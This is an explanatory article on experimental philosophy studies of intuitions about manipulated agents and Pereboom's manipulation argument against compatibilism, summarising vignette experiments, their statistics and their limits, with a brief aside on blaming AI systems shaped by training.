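# Experimental Philosophy of Intuitions about Manipulated Humans and Programmed Machines

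## Manipulation arguments and how their intuitions are tested

Experimental philosophy uses the methods of the social sciences, especially surveys, to test factual claims that philosophers' arguments depend on. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, count free will among the field's earliest subjects. Philosophers had often asserted that ordinary people naturally think freedom and determinism are incompatible, and in the mid-2000s some of them began testing this. Some studies use stories in which someone else has shaped a person's desires, and test whether readers still hold that person responsible for acting on them. A newer line of research examines how people blame robots and AI systems.

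Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every decision. Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that if determinism is true, no one acts freely or is morally responsible. A person can hold either view without an opinion on whether determinism is true.

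The responsibility in question is a demanding kind that the philosopher Derk Pereboom ties to "basic desert". A wrongdoer who is responsible in this sense deserves blame simply for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. In milder senses, holding wrongdoers responsible may mean asking them for reasons or demanding an apology, to protect ourselves or to mend a relationship. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, point out that if accepting that people are responsible in these milder senses made someone a compatibilist, virtually everyone would be one.

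### Professor Plum

Compatibilists think an action can be free even if it is causally determined, so they need to explain what makes it free. Most of their accounts appeal to the agent's psychology. Pereboom describes a man who satisfies several of these accounts at once, but whom he expects readers to be reluctant to blame. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out the 2014 version. Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for personal advantage, and does so. The decision is in character, since Plum is often selfish, and no irresistible desire drives him to it (a condition that goes back to David Hume). He wants to kill her and also wants that desire to move him, as Harry Frankfurt's theory requires. He responds to reasons, since he would have refrained if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also grasp moral reasons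 and act on them, and he usually does when his selfish reasons are weak.

All of this holds in four versions of the story, which differ only in how Plum came to reason as he did. In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter his brain states by a radio-like technology. Just before he begins to think the matter over, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. If they had not pressed it, he would have let White live. In Case 2, the neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life to reason in a way that will lead to the same decision in exactly these circumstances. In Case 3, his community, rather than neuroscientists, trained him to be egoistic, and the training was complete before he was able to resist or change it. In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and nobody has manipulated him. The brain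 process behind the decision is the same in all four cases.

Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, and Cohen, in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism*, each reconstruct the argument in numbered steps. With one tacit premise added (number 4), it runs:

1. Plum is not morally responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between Cases 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 can explain in a principled way why Plum would be responsible in the later case of the pair but not in the earlier.
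3. Therefore Plum is not morally responsible in Case 4.
4. Plum in Case 4 is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so if he is not responsible, no one in such a world is.
5. Therefore compatibilism is false.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which Pereboom defends one pair of cases at a time. It seems irrelevant whether the programming happens seconds or forty years before the killing, and strict training does not appear to restore the responsibility that programming removes. The step from Case 3 to Case 4 is harder to defend, because the agents who shape Plum in the earlier cases are absent from Case 4. Pereboom answers that Plum would still seem blameless if a machine that came into being by chance replaced the neuroscientists. This is a prediction about how readers will react, and experimenters have since tested it.

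Pereboom has revised Case 1 to answer objections. In the 2001 version, the neuroscientists produced Plum's states from moment to moment, and critics objected that a man controlled in this way was hardly an agent. Pereboom therefore reduced the intervention to one brief push, comparable to the effect of bad news or a nasty smell on someone's behaviour. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* sets the push at exactly 15 "egoistic strength units", the least that will secure the decision. If Plum had just received a pay rise, the decision would have required 16 units and he would have refrained, so the push was not irresistible. The compatibilist Eddy Nahmias suspected that readers silently assume the neuroscientists would increase the dose if Plum proved kinder than expected. Pereboom responds by stipulating that their equipment cannot go above 15, though readers may not keep all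 these details in mind.

Pereboom intends the argument for people who have not yet taken a side, and he accepts that a compatibilist can consider Case 1 and still find Plum responsible without being irrational. The argument's strength therefore depends on how fair-minded readers react to it.

### The soft line and the hard line

Compatibilists have two replies. One, the soft-line reply, is that manipulation damages something freedom requires. On this view, the manipulated Plum is not responsible, but ordinary people in a deterministic world have not been damaged in this way, so premise 2 fails. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes two forms the damage could take. The first is corrupted information. To ensure that a child grows up to kill a particular woman, a manipulator would presumably have to feed him lies about her and hide peaceful alternatives from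 him. The second is deep self discordance, a mismatch between an action and what people think the agent is, or wants, deep down. Most people don't believe that an infant's mind is a blank slate, so they may picture the victim's real values surviving underneath the implanted ones.

Some soft-liners hold that another agent's purposeful involvement, rather than any damage to the victim's values or beliefs, removes responsibility. Buckareff argues that the button in Case 1 prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all, because the causal path to his decision includes somebody else's intention.

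The soft line remains vulnerable because an opponent can always write a new story in which the alleged damage is missing. The best known is Alfred Mele's story of Ernie. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its laws, and she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform the action that brings the event about. This is a creation case: a designer produces the agent's whole psychology from the start, so no earlier values are overwritten. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, expect many readers to excuse Ernie. Sripada, by contrast, believes that creation cases produce no impression of unfreedom.

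According to the hard-line reply, a manipulated agent who has suffered no damage is free, and premise 1 is false. Frankfurt imagined a devil or neurologist who gives a man a stable character and then leaves him alone, and saw no reason why such a man could not act freely and be responsible. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, defends this reply but grants that the judgment he is resisting is attractive. He takes the four cases in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded person should begin undecided about ordinary Plum in Case 4 and, if the cases do not differ in any relevant way, should be equally undecided about Case 1. Pereboom replies that an open-minded person should begin undecided but willing to learn, and may learn from Case 1.

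Other hard-liners try to explain away the intuition that Plum is not responsible. Readers may focus so much on blaming the neuroscientists that they excuse Plum. Or, as John Martin Fischer has suggested, they may notice that Plum lacks autonomy and mistake this for a lack of responsibility. Both explanations are guesses about readers' psychology. Fischer himself uses both the soft-line and hard-line replies, excusing Plum in Case 1 but holding him responsible in Case 2.

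### Which feature produces the impression

Sripada distinguishes the question of whether a manipulated agent seems unfree from the question of which features of the story make him seem so. Incompatibilists and most compatibilists agree that he seems unfree, but they disagree about why. Incompatibilists think we react to the fact that Plum is not the ultimate source of his action, meaning that something outside his control fully explains it. If determinism is true, the same holds for everyone, so the verdict on Plum extends to all of us. But if we are reacting to the damage done to Plum, the verdict applies only to people who have been damaged.

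Readers can usually tell whether Plum seems unfree to them, but introspection is a poor guide to why he does. Sripada gives two reasons. First, people who read the same few lines may imagine different events. Compatibilists seem to picture an injured mind and incompatibilists a healthy one. Second, even when readers imagine the same events, any interesting case combines many features, and a large body of psychological research finds that people are bad at identifying which feature of a situation caused their response. Thinking harder about Plum will not separate the features, but an experimenter can do so by changing one and leaving the others alone, or by asking readers what they believed about the victim and comparing their answers with their verdicts.

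Even a clear finding that readers respond to damage would not show that damage is what matters for responsibility. But the manipulation argument relies on the reaction to Plum as evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on what readers are reacting to.

### How a vignette study works

Researchers usually test intuitions about manipulation with vignette studies, in which people read a short story, usually in one of several versions, and rate statements about it. In Sripada's first study, for example, all 240 participants read about Bill, who sees a Mrs. White jogging in the park, hates her, thinks the matter over calmly, kills her and afterwards fully endorses what he did. They also read about Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, who planned to take a baby from an orphanage and raise it to want Mrs. White dead. Half of the participants read that Dr. Z carried out this plan on Bill without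 Bill ever knowing. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs. White purely by chance.

In a true experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a text. With enough participants, differences in harshness, religiosity or attentiveness tend to even out between the groups, as do differences that nobody thought to measure. A gap in the ratings too large to be due to chance must then come from the text, which allows a conclusion about causes. In a 2006 study, by contrast, Nahmias and his colleagues gave all participants the same story, about a woman who steals a necklace in a universe that replays itself identically each time. Sytsma and his co-authors class this study as descriptive. A study of this kind measures how common an opinion is but cannot isolate what influenced it.

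Random assignment can show that a gap in ratings comes from a difference between the versions of a case, but the versions may differ in several ways at once. Bill's two histories differ in whether a manipulator succeeded and also in who brought him up and how. A lower rating for the indoctrinated Bill would therefore show that something in his history matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

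Participants rate how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement, commonly on a scale from 1 to 7. Sripada used three statements to measure judgments about freedom. They said that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will, that he was in control of whether he killed her, and that he is morally responsible for killing her. On his scale 1 means strong agreement, but other researchers often put agreement at the top, so readers have to check the direction before comparing numbers. An average near 4 can mean that most people were undecided, or that half were sure of one answer and half of the other. Participants may also understand "responsible" in a sense other than basic desert, and their ratings don't show which sense they had in mind.

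Researchers use comprehension checks, which are questions that the text answers, to test whether participants understood the story. For Bill's story, they could ask whether Dr. Z went through with the plan. They commonly exclude participants who fail, because those participants' verdicts are not about the story as written. But if one version is harder to follow, more of its readers will be excluded, and the randomly assigned groups may no longer be comparable. A strict check can also leave a sample of unusually careful readers, who may not judge as the public does. Preregistration, in which researchers record their design and predictions before they collect data, helps if it includes the exclusion rule, because researchers then cannot choose the rule that gives the result they prefer.

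### Two meanings of "bypassing"

Researchers throughout this literature use "bypassing" for two quite different things, so a finding about one is not a finding about the other.

An agent's mental states are bypassed when the agent's beliefs, desires and decisions play no part in producing the action. Suppose an electrode makes Anna's arm swing out and hit a passer-by while she is trying to keep still. Anna's desires have no effect on her arm's movement. Nahmias uses this sense of bypassing when he writes of actions caused in a way that leaves the agent's mental states idle.

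In bypassing of reasoning, an agent's desires produce the action, but those desires were instilled by a process that did not involve her own reasoning. One example is Mele's story of Sally, which De Marco and Cyr retell. Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. Overnight, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of a killer. In the morning she notices a surprising desire to kill her neighbour, reflects on it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, makes a plan and carries it out. Her desires and deliberation produce the killing, but her reasoning played no part in how she acquired her new values. De Marco, writing alone, likewise uses "bypassing" for attitudes acquired in a way that bypassed the agent's capacities for control over her mental life.

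Plum's mental states are not bypassed in any of the four cases, since his own reasoning leads to the killing each time. The button in Case 1 does, however, influence him in a way that bypasses his reasoning. Ordinary determinism involves neither kind of bypassing because, as Björnsson and Pereboom explain, earlier events can cause an action by affecting what the agent believes and wants. It is therefore a misunderstanding of determinism to think that desires have no effect on what people do in a deterministic world, whereas the psychologists in Sally's story really do bypass her reasoning. The bypassing hypothesis, which attributes most denials of responsibility under determinism to this misunderstanding of determinism, concerns only the bypassing of mental states.

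The same question arises for machines, because designers and training produce the dispositions an AI system acts on. Someone who declines to blame such a system may be responding to its designer, to a supposed defect in it, or to the fact that it is not the ultimate source of what it does. If the system was trained from scratch, the closest human parallel is Ernie rather than Sally, because it had no earlier values to erase.

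## Experiments that compare manipulators with blind causes

Pereboom expects a reader who excuses Plum in Case 1 to find no reason to stop excusing him by Case 4. In 2013 Adam Feltz tested the four cases on ordinary people. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports that their ratings of free will, moral responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four cases. When Feltz combined the three ratings, the average fell below the midpoint of the scale only when another agent intentionally and directly manipulated the man, so people did not, on balance, deny responsibility after genetic programming, cultural training or plain determinism.

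Feltz also wrote versions in which a brain tumour replaced the manipulator. The tumour lowered judgments of responsibility significantly less than an intentional agent did. Pereboom holds that Plum would seem just as blameless if a machine that came into being by chance did the neuroscientists' work. A tumour is about as close to such a machine as real life offers, so this result is awkward for his view.

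Feltz concluded that the general pattern of answers did not support Pereboom's predictions. Pereboom could fairly reply that people who treat Case 1 and Case 4 differently are being inconsistent, and that his argument is meant to show them this. But that reply gives up the idea that people will extend their verdict from one case to the next without help. We also can't tell from the ratings what people were reacting to, because neighbouring cases differ in several ways at once. Other researchers have therefore written stories that differ in a single feature.

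### A government and its workers

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, varied a third party's intentions and kept the wrongdoer's situation the same. Their main story is set in a small Eastern European country in the 1950s. The government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, causing a food shortage. A group of industrial workers hears on the government news channel that a village has a surplus. They raid it, steal the food and kill innocent people. In one version the government is plotting a war and has planned all of this without the workers' knowledge. In the other it causes the shortage by mistake while launching an economic programme, and it feels terrible about the result.

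In the first study, with 78 participants, agreement that the workers should be blamed averaged 5.32 after the accident and 4.35 after the plot. For the government, the average was 5.05 after the accident and 6.27 after the plot. An obvious explanation is that people have a fixed amount of blame to assign, so they blame the workers less when they blame the government more.

Phillips and Shaw have two pieces of evidence against this. In their second study, 334 people read only about the plotting government. The workers raided either the Shaki village, as the government had planned, or the Nobi village on the other side of the country, which the government had not planned. People blamed the government about equally in both versions (6.05 and 6.01). They blamed the workers slightly less when the raid followed the plan (3.89) than when it did not (4.27).

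The second piece of evidence comes from a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate judgment. In a study of 405 people that used four stories, the third party's bad intention lowered blame for the wrongdoer by 0.73 points. About 0.49 points of this reduction ran through agreement that the third party *made* the wrongdoer act. Almost none ran through judgments that the third party had acted wrongly.

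Participants might also have imagined a harsher famine when the government caused it on purpose. In the last study, which used the same four stories with 300 people, Phillips and Shaw asked some participants whether the situation had caused the wrongdoer to act. The third party's intention made no difference to their answers, but it did raise agreement, from 3.51 to 5.27, that the third party made the wrongdoer act. Participants apparently pictured the same hardship either way, but saw the workers as under somebody's control when the hardship was planned.

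The mediation results are weaker than the blame results. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version of the story, we know that the version caused the difference in blame. But each participant gave both the causal judgment and the blame judgment, so either could have influenced the other. Phillips and Shaw tested both directions in their third study. The analysis in which the causal judgment ("the government caused it") influences blame was barely significant, and the reverse analysis fell just short of significance.

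One agent's intention also seems to reduce another's blame only if the first agent intended what the other did. Phillips and Shaw discuss an earlier experiment by Lagnado and Channon, in which a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and the ambulance centre then ignores her call. People blamed the ambulance centre no less when the overdose was deliberate. The wife wanted her husband dead, but she didn't plan for the ambulance centre to ignore her call, whereas the government planned what the workers would do.

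Nobody tampers with the workers' minds. They act because they are hungry. A manipulator's intention can therefore lower blame by between a third of a point and a full point even when the manipulator doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. Pereboom's neuroscientists, by contrast, do considerably more than arrange a man's circumstances.

### Seven experiments on a chain of causes

Murray and Lombrozo tested which features of a manipulator affect people's judgments. All their stories have the same five events: a first cause acts, the act has an effect, the effect leads a second cause to act, this second act has its own effect, and somebody dies. Each cause comes in a more and a less agent-like form, so each story has four versions, and six stories gave 24 texts per experiment. Each experiment had 480 participants, who each read one text, and the seven experiments had 3,360 participants in total.

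One of the six stories takes place in Manhattan. Cedric is having breakfast outside a bistro, across the table from a businessman and his dog. A tourist at the top of the skyscraper behind them dislikes New Yorkers and has a complicated plan to kill Cedric. The tourist drops a pill, which falls 47 floors into a cup of coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He jumps up on purpose, the table goes over, and Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies, as the tourist foresaw.

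In the contrasting version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee. The coffee splashes the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, and he jumps up to kill Cedric. In two more versions, the dog replaces the businessman and knocks over the table by accident. Other stories use inanimate objects or robots as the non-human causes. Two extra paragraphs in each text state who intended and foresaw what.

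Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each cause was morally responsible for the death, exercised free will in bringing it about, deserved blame for it and caused it. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings into one responsibility score, because people who gave one high rating tended to give the others high ratings too. They excluded another 121 to 202 people from each experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension question or answering from a repeated IP address. Exclusion rates did not differ reliably between versions of the stories, so the groups remained comparable.

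In Experiment 1, the second agent who intended the death averaged 5.74 after a blind cause like the pigeon and 3.52 after a full manipulator like the tourist. The second average combines quite different ratings, since people clearly denied that he exercised free will (2.64) but leaned towards agreeing that he caused the death (4.52).

Unlike the pigeon, the tourist is human, acts on purpose, foresees what will happen, wants the businessman to act, wants Cedric dead, and gets his way by drugging the businessman. In Experiments 2 to 7, Murray and Lombrozo added these features one at a time. The table gives the average score of the second agent in his more agent-like form.

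| Experiment | Feature of the first cause | Score without it | Score with it | Reliable effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the features below together | 5.74 | 3.52 | Yes (p < .001) |
| 2 | Being human | 2.77 | 2.75 | No (p = .919) |
| 3 | Acting intentionally | 3.96 | 3.63 | No (p = .057) |
| 4 | Foreseeing what the second agent will do | 3.92 | 4.20 | No (p = .090) |
| 5 | Intending what the second agent does | 5.83 | 5.47 | Yes (p = .001) |
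| 6 | Intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 | Yes, if the second agent also intends it (p = .008) |
| 7 | Bypassing the second agent's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 | Yes (p < .001) |

The p value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the feature made no difference, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. Scores are lower in Experiments 2 to 4 because the second agent does not intend the death. In Experiment 2, the businessman is only startled. In Experiment 3, he jumps up on purpose to avoid the hot coffee, and in Experiment 4 he also foresees that Cedric will die.

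Having a human at the start of the chain made no difference. It also didn't reliably matter whether the tourist dropped the nut on purpose because it was bad, or whether he foresaw that it would land in the coffee and make the businessman jump. The result in Experiment 3 came close to significance, and Murray and Lombrozo think that any real effect there is small. In Experiment 4, participants rated the businessman slightly more responsible when the tourist foresaw his reaction, which is the opposite of the expected direction.

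Scores began to fall when the first agent intended to affect the second. In Experiment 5 the tourist drops the nut to fluster the businessman, with no idea that anyone will be hurt. In Experiment 6 he also wants Cedric dead, and he knows that the businessman would rather kill than be scalded. In both versions of Experiment 7 the tourist has the same plan to have Cedric killed, but he carries it out either with the nut, which changes the businessman's surroundings, or with the pill, which changes what the businessman wants.

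Murray and Lombrozo write of bypassing the agent's "mental states". They explain in a note that the agent's normal mental states are typically bypassed, since the implanted desire has to overpower them or be shielded from them, but that the implanted desire itself is not. The businessman still acts on the desire that the drug gives him, so the experiment concerns bypassing of reasoning, not actions in which the agent's desires play no part.

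The effects in Experiments 5 and 6 are less certain than the p values suggest. In Experiment 5, the test pools second agents who intend the death with those who only foresee it. The gap for intending agents alone is 0.36, which is borderline given how widely individual answers varied. In Experiment 6, the tourist's wish to kill made a significant difference only in the half where the businessman also wanted Cedric dead, not across the whole experiment.

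The version with the murderous tourist and the nut appears in both Experiment 6 and Experiment 7. One group of participants gave the intending second agent 4.87, and the other gave him 5.42. This difference between samples is about as large as the whole effect in Experiment 6, which is another reason to treat that effect with care. The drop of 1.79 in Experiment 7 is far too large to be a chance difference of this kind. The score for full manipulation was also stable, at 3.52 in Experiment 1 and 3.63 in Experiment 7.

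Murray and Lombrozo also looked at ratings of the first cause. In Experiment 5, the tourist who intends the businessman's action was rated 5.43 for responsibility when the businessman merely foresaw the death, but 4.95 when the businessman intended it. The businessman acts later and cannot influence the tourist, so manipulation cannot explain the difference. Anyone in a chain of causes seems to be judged somewhat less responsible when someone else in it intends the harm. Earlier researchers who concluded that manipulation lowers responsibility may have partly measured this general effect.

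To separate the two, Murray and Lombrozo compared the first cause's effect on the second with the second's effect on the first. The first effect was significantly larger only in Experiments 1 and 7, the two with bypassing. They conclude that bypassing is what makes manipulation special. In Experiment 7, however, the first agent scored between 5.90 and 6.50 on a scale that ends at 7, so the second agent had little room to affect his score. The comparison in Experiment 1 is less open to this objection, because a pigeon's score can vary freely.

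### The counterfactual account

Murray and Lombrozo explain the whole pattern by what would have happened if things had gone a little differently. They start from Lombrozo's earlier theory that people judge X to have caused an outcome to the extent that the outcome would not have happened without X, and would still have depended on X if the circumstances had been different.

Intentions make such a dependence robust. If a wall keeps Romeo from Juliet, he looks for a way round it, whereas iron filings that cannot reach a magnet stay where they are. A killer who plans each step will likewise adjust when one fails. The more of the causal chain an agent intends, the more firmly the outcome depends on that agent's mind, and the more responsible the agent seems.

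The account also covers the effect of one agent on another. If an outcome depends heavily on what one person wants, it usually depends less on what anyone else wants. In the case with the nut, Cedric dies because the businessman is willing to kill to avoid a scald, and Cedric would have lived if a gentler man had been in his place. The businessman's character hardly matters in the case with the pill, because the drug would make him a killer anyway.

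The same reasoning applies to the puzzling effect of the businessman on the tourist. A mob boss who hires a hitman gives up some control over the killing, because the hitman might disobey. A hockey player who deliberately deflects a team-mate's shot into the net takes some of the credit for the goal, though he did not influence the shot itself.

This account fits the large differences well, but Murray and Lombrozo describe their approach as somewhat exploratory, and they proposed the account to explain results they already had. They did not ask participants what would have happened if the businessman had been gentler, or if the pill had missed the cup. Phillips and Shaw's question about whether the government "made" the workers attack comes closer to measuring the judgment that the account relies on. Experiment 4 fits the account less well than the others. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that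 foresight, too, makes an outcome depend more firmly on the agent, though less so than intention. If so, we would expect a tourist with foresight to reduce the businessman's responsibility slightly, but he did not reduce it at all.

### What the results mean for the manipulation argument

Murray and Lombrozo believe that their findings create a dilemma for manipulation arguments. Among second agents who intended the death, the average rating fell below the midpoint only when the manipulator bypassed the agent's reasoning, and determinism as such does not bypass reasoning. So if the manipulator in the argument uses a drug, the manipulated agent differs from an ordinary person in a relevant way. If he uses only a nut, people hold the manipulated agent responsible, and the argument lacks the intuition it starts from, that the agent is not responsible.

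The design supports a weaker conclusion. De Marco and Cyr observe that the businessman who would rather kill than be scalded already has something badly wrong with him, while the drugged businessman is presumably a normal man. The two versions therefore differ in how much the first cause changes him, as well as in whether there is a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr make this point about the comparison with a blind cause, but it applies equally to Experiment 7, which uses the same two businessmen. Participants may have excused the drugged man because his reasoning played no part in forming the desire, or because the killing was so unlike him. The second explanation is close to Sripada's idea of deep self discordance.

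The experiments also lack a case in which a blind cause bypasses the agent's reasoning, such as one where the pigeon drops the pill. They include manipulators who bypass it and manipulators who don't, but this doesn't show whether bypassing excuses the agent by itself or only when somebody intends it. Feltz's tumour case comes closer to testing this, and his result suggests that an intentional agent adds to the excuse. In every story, the manipulation also affects only particular people. Latham and Tierney suspect, in *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, that this lowers responsibility by itself.

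Even a perfect experiment would show only what lowers the ratings, not whether it should. If jurors were more lenient towards good-looking defendants, that wouldn't show that good looks excuse a crime. Murray and Lombrozo treat bypassing as a relevant difference between the drugged man and an ordinary one, and most people would probably agree, but showing that it is relevant takes a moral argument.

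An incompatibilist can accept all these results but explain them differently. On this view, everyone's actions have causes beyond their control, and a mind-altering pill makes obvious what we fail to notice in daily life. Gunnar Björnsson develops this idea in a talk, *Having your strings pulled*. He argues that there are strong reasons to doubt that manipulation seems to excuse agents because it seems to bypass their rational control. He thinks manipulation arguments work by drawing attention to outside causes that people otherwise overlook. He adds that the same stories obscure some of the agent's own contributions, so a compatibilist can explain the reaction away as a different error.

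If attention to outside causes is what excuses an agent, a blind cause should excuse as much as a manipulator once readers see clearly that the action depends on it. The pigeon case is a poor test of this prediction because readers will naturally attribute Cedric's death to the businessman's own murderous character and treat the nut as only the trigger. A proper test needs a blind cause that changes what the agent wants, as a disease might. Feltz's tumour case is a better test, and the tumour excused its victim less than a manipulator did. That result counts against the prediction, though participants may have found it easier to see how a manipulator's plan led to the deed than how a tumour did.

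### Subjection to another's will

Some soft-line compatibilists would welcome the finding that intentions matter, because they excuse a manipulated person on the grounds that he is subject to another agent's will. De Marco and Cyr (2024) compare several versions of this idea in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*.

Gideon Yaffe imagines two people who grow up confined to a dark room and become docile. A captor arranged the first person's upbringing to make him docile, while the second ended up there through bad luck. The captor would correct his victim if he started to become rebellious, but nothing would stop the second person from becoming rebellious. The first person therefore has fewer possible lives open to him than the second.

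Robyn Repko Waller proposes a simpler rule. A person deserves less blame for an action if someone else effectively intended that action and intervened to bring it about, unless the person deliberately got them to do so. Marcela Herdova holds that the victim of manipulation has become the manipulator's tool, and she lists typical signs of this, such as the manipulator having a stake in what the victim does.

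Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offer the version closest to Murray and Lombrozo's own account. They look for the earlier event on which an action depends most firmly, and they require that event to lie in the agent's own psychology. In the story of Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote, that event is Diana's decision. Suppose Ernie has made his decision, but then his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets what he was about to do. Ernie could not have allowed for the message, but Diana would have foreseen it and built the zygote differently. The action therefore depends more firmly on her decision than on his.

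These views give an answer about Ernie, which their main rival cannot do. The rival says manipulated people lose responsibility because their reasoning is bypassed, but Ernie had no earlier values or reasoning for Diana to bypass. However, these views fit natural accidents poorly. De Marco and Cyr compare kind Sally, whom psychologists give a killer's values overnight, with Natalie, who changes in much the same way because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. They expect many people to excuse both women, even though no one's will caused Natalie's change.

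Defenders often accept this result, so De Marco and Cyr add cases in which the manipulation goes wrong. In one, the psychologists want Sally to kill George, but they make a slight error and she kills her other neighbour, Henry. In another, they have the wrong address and operate on Sally instead of Hallie. Sally seems no more responsible in these cases than in the original, yet no one intended her to do what she did, so Waller's rule does not cover her.

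Manipulation that succeeds by luck is a problem for Deery and Nahmias's view. In another of De Marco and Cyr's stories, a novice brain surgeon tries to turn a kind woman, Nelida, into a killer and succeeds by luck. Most of his later patients die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Almost any small change would have made the operation on Nelida fail, so her killing depends far more firmly on her own decision than on the surgeon's. Deery and Nahmias's view therefore implies that she is responsible, but De Marco and Cyr doubt that many readers will agree.

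Waller's rule also applies too widely. If a friend suggests that cranky Carl eat a Snickers bar and he does, the friend has effectively intended the action and intervened to bring it about. Carl then deserves less blame for eating it, by the same rule that excuses Ernie. Waller can answer that the reduction is tiny, but her rule doesn't explain why Ernie's should be larger.

De Marco and Cyr rely on their own sense of what readers will say about these cases, but there is some evidence about one of them. Like Sally when she kills the wrong neighbour, the workers who raid the Nobi village were pushed by a manipulator into a different crime from the one he had in mind. People blamed them more than the workers who followed the plan, as Waller's rule would suggest, but only by 0.38 points. Deery and Nahmias cite experiments by Phillips and Shaw and by Murray and Lombrozo in support of their view.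 De Marco and Cyr reply that the differences in Phillips and Shaw's study are small and that nobody in it undergoes a radical change of values. The present evidence favours De Marco and Cyr. Another person's will makes some difference to ordinary judgments, but in Murray and Lombrozo's stories, changing what the agent wants made about three times as much difference as the other person's intention to kill.

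Ernie's case gives views that focus on the manipulator their clearest advantage, but Murray and Lombrozo tested nothing like it. The closest case in these experiments is Feltz's version of genetic programming, in which the manipulator also works from the beginning of a life. The average verdict there did not fall below the midpoint, so on balance people did not excuse the designed man.

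## Whether it matters that everyone is affected in the same way

In Cases 2 and 3, Pereboom introduces Plum as an ordinary human being except for his programming or training, and nothing suggests that anyone else in his world had the same treatment. In Case 4, determinism is true of the whole universe. The step from Case 3 to Case 4 therefore removes the trainers and also changes who is affected, from one man to everyone. This second change may explain some of the difference that Feltz found between manipulation and determinism. It cannot explain Murray and Lombrozo's results, because the first cause acts on a single victim in every version of their stories.

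There are good reasons to expect readers' judgments to depend on how many people are manipulated. If only Plum's character was engineered, he seems to lack something that the people around him have. If everyone's was, he is no worse off than his neighbours, and excusing him would mean excusing all of them, including whoever manipulated him and, if the story is about our own world, the reader.

### Four stories about Katie

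Andrew Latham and Hannah Tierney call manipulation "existential" when it affects some people but not all, and "universal" when it affects everyone. They predicted that people would judge an agent less free and less responsible in the existential case. They tested this on 400 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and published the results in *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* (2023).

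Each participant read one of four stories about a woman called Katie. In one, scientists and philosophers agree that upbringing plays no important role in determining what people do, but Katie is an exception whose upbringing determines her behaviour. Her elders raised her from birth to make decisions that almost always benefit her, and she could not have prevented it. In the matching story, the experts agree that upbringing does play an important role, and Katie is like everyone else. The other two stories replace upbringing with the past and the laws of nature, which determine only Katie's behaviour in one story and everyone's in the other.

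The rest is the same in all four. Katie comes to want to kill a man called Mr. Plum. She can regulate her behaviour by moral reasoning and would act differently if she had different reasons, but in these circumstances her desire to kill him is stronger than any competing desire. She kills him and afterwards identifies with the desire and the act. Participants then rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether she killed him of her own free will and whether she is morally responsible for it.

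| What determines Katie's behaviour | Who else it affects | Participants | Free will: average (share agreeing) | Responsibility: average (share agreeing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | No one | 70 | 4.60 (54.3%) | 5.41 (75.7%) |
| Upbringing | Everyone | 68 | 5.72 (92.7%) | 5.82 (89.7%) |
| Past and laws of nature | No one | 61 | 4.34 (44.3%) | 4.97 (62.3%) |
| Past and laws of nature | Everyone | 74 | 5.45 (78.3%) | 5.69 (91.9%) |

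Katie's average rating across both questions was 4.83 when she alone was affected and 5.67 when everyone was, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the cause was her upbringing or natural law made no significant difference. If anything, participants were slightly more willing to hold her responsible when the cause was her upbringing, the opposite of what someone who blames the manipulator would expect.

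Scope affected judgments of free will about twice as much as judgments of responsibility, with gaps of 1.11 and 0.57 points. In the two upbringing stories, which are the closest to Pereboom's cases, the gap for responsibility was only 0.41, and on its own this falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The manipulation argument is about responsibility, so the evidence is weakest for the judgments most relevant to it.

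Latham and Tierney think their result leaves Pereboom without a good version of his argument. He could rewrite Cases 1 to 3 so that everyone is manipulated, which would make them match Case 4, but people who read such a story held Katie responsible. He could instead rewrite Case 4 so that Plum is the only determined person in the universe. Readers might then excuse Plum, but we could not infer anything from that about ordinary people in a world where everyone is determined.

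### How far the result reaches

Almost a third of the sample (127 people) was excluded for failing strict comprehension checks or leaving questions unanswered. After the stories in which Katie is the exception, participants had to agree that her upbringing, or the past and the laws, completely determines her actions, and disagree that the same holds for most people. After the other two stories, they had to agree with both statements. The statement about "most people" did not mention the story, so some participants may have answered it from their beliefs about real life. Someone who doubts that upbringing fixes what real people do would then have failed the check when the story applied to everyone and passed it when Katie was the exception.

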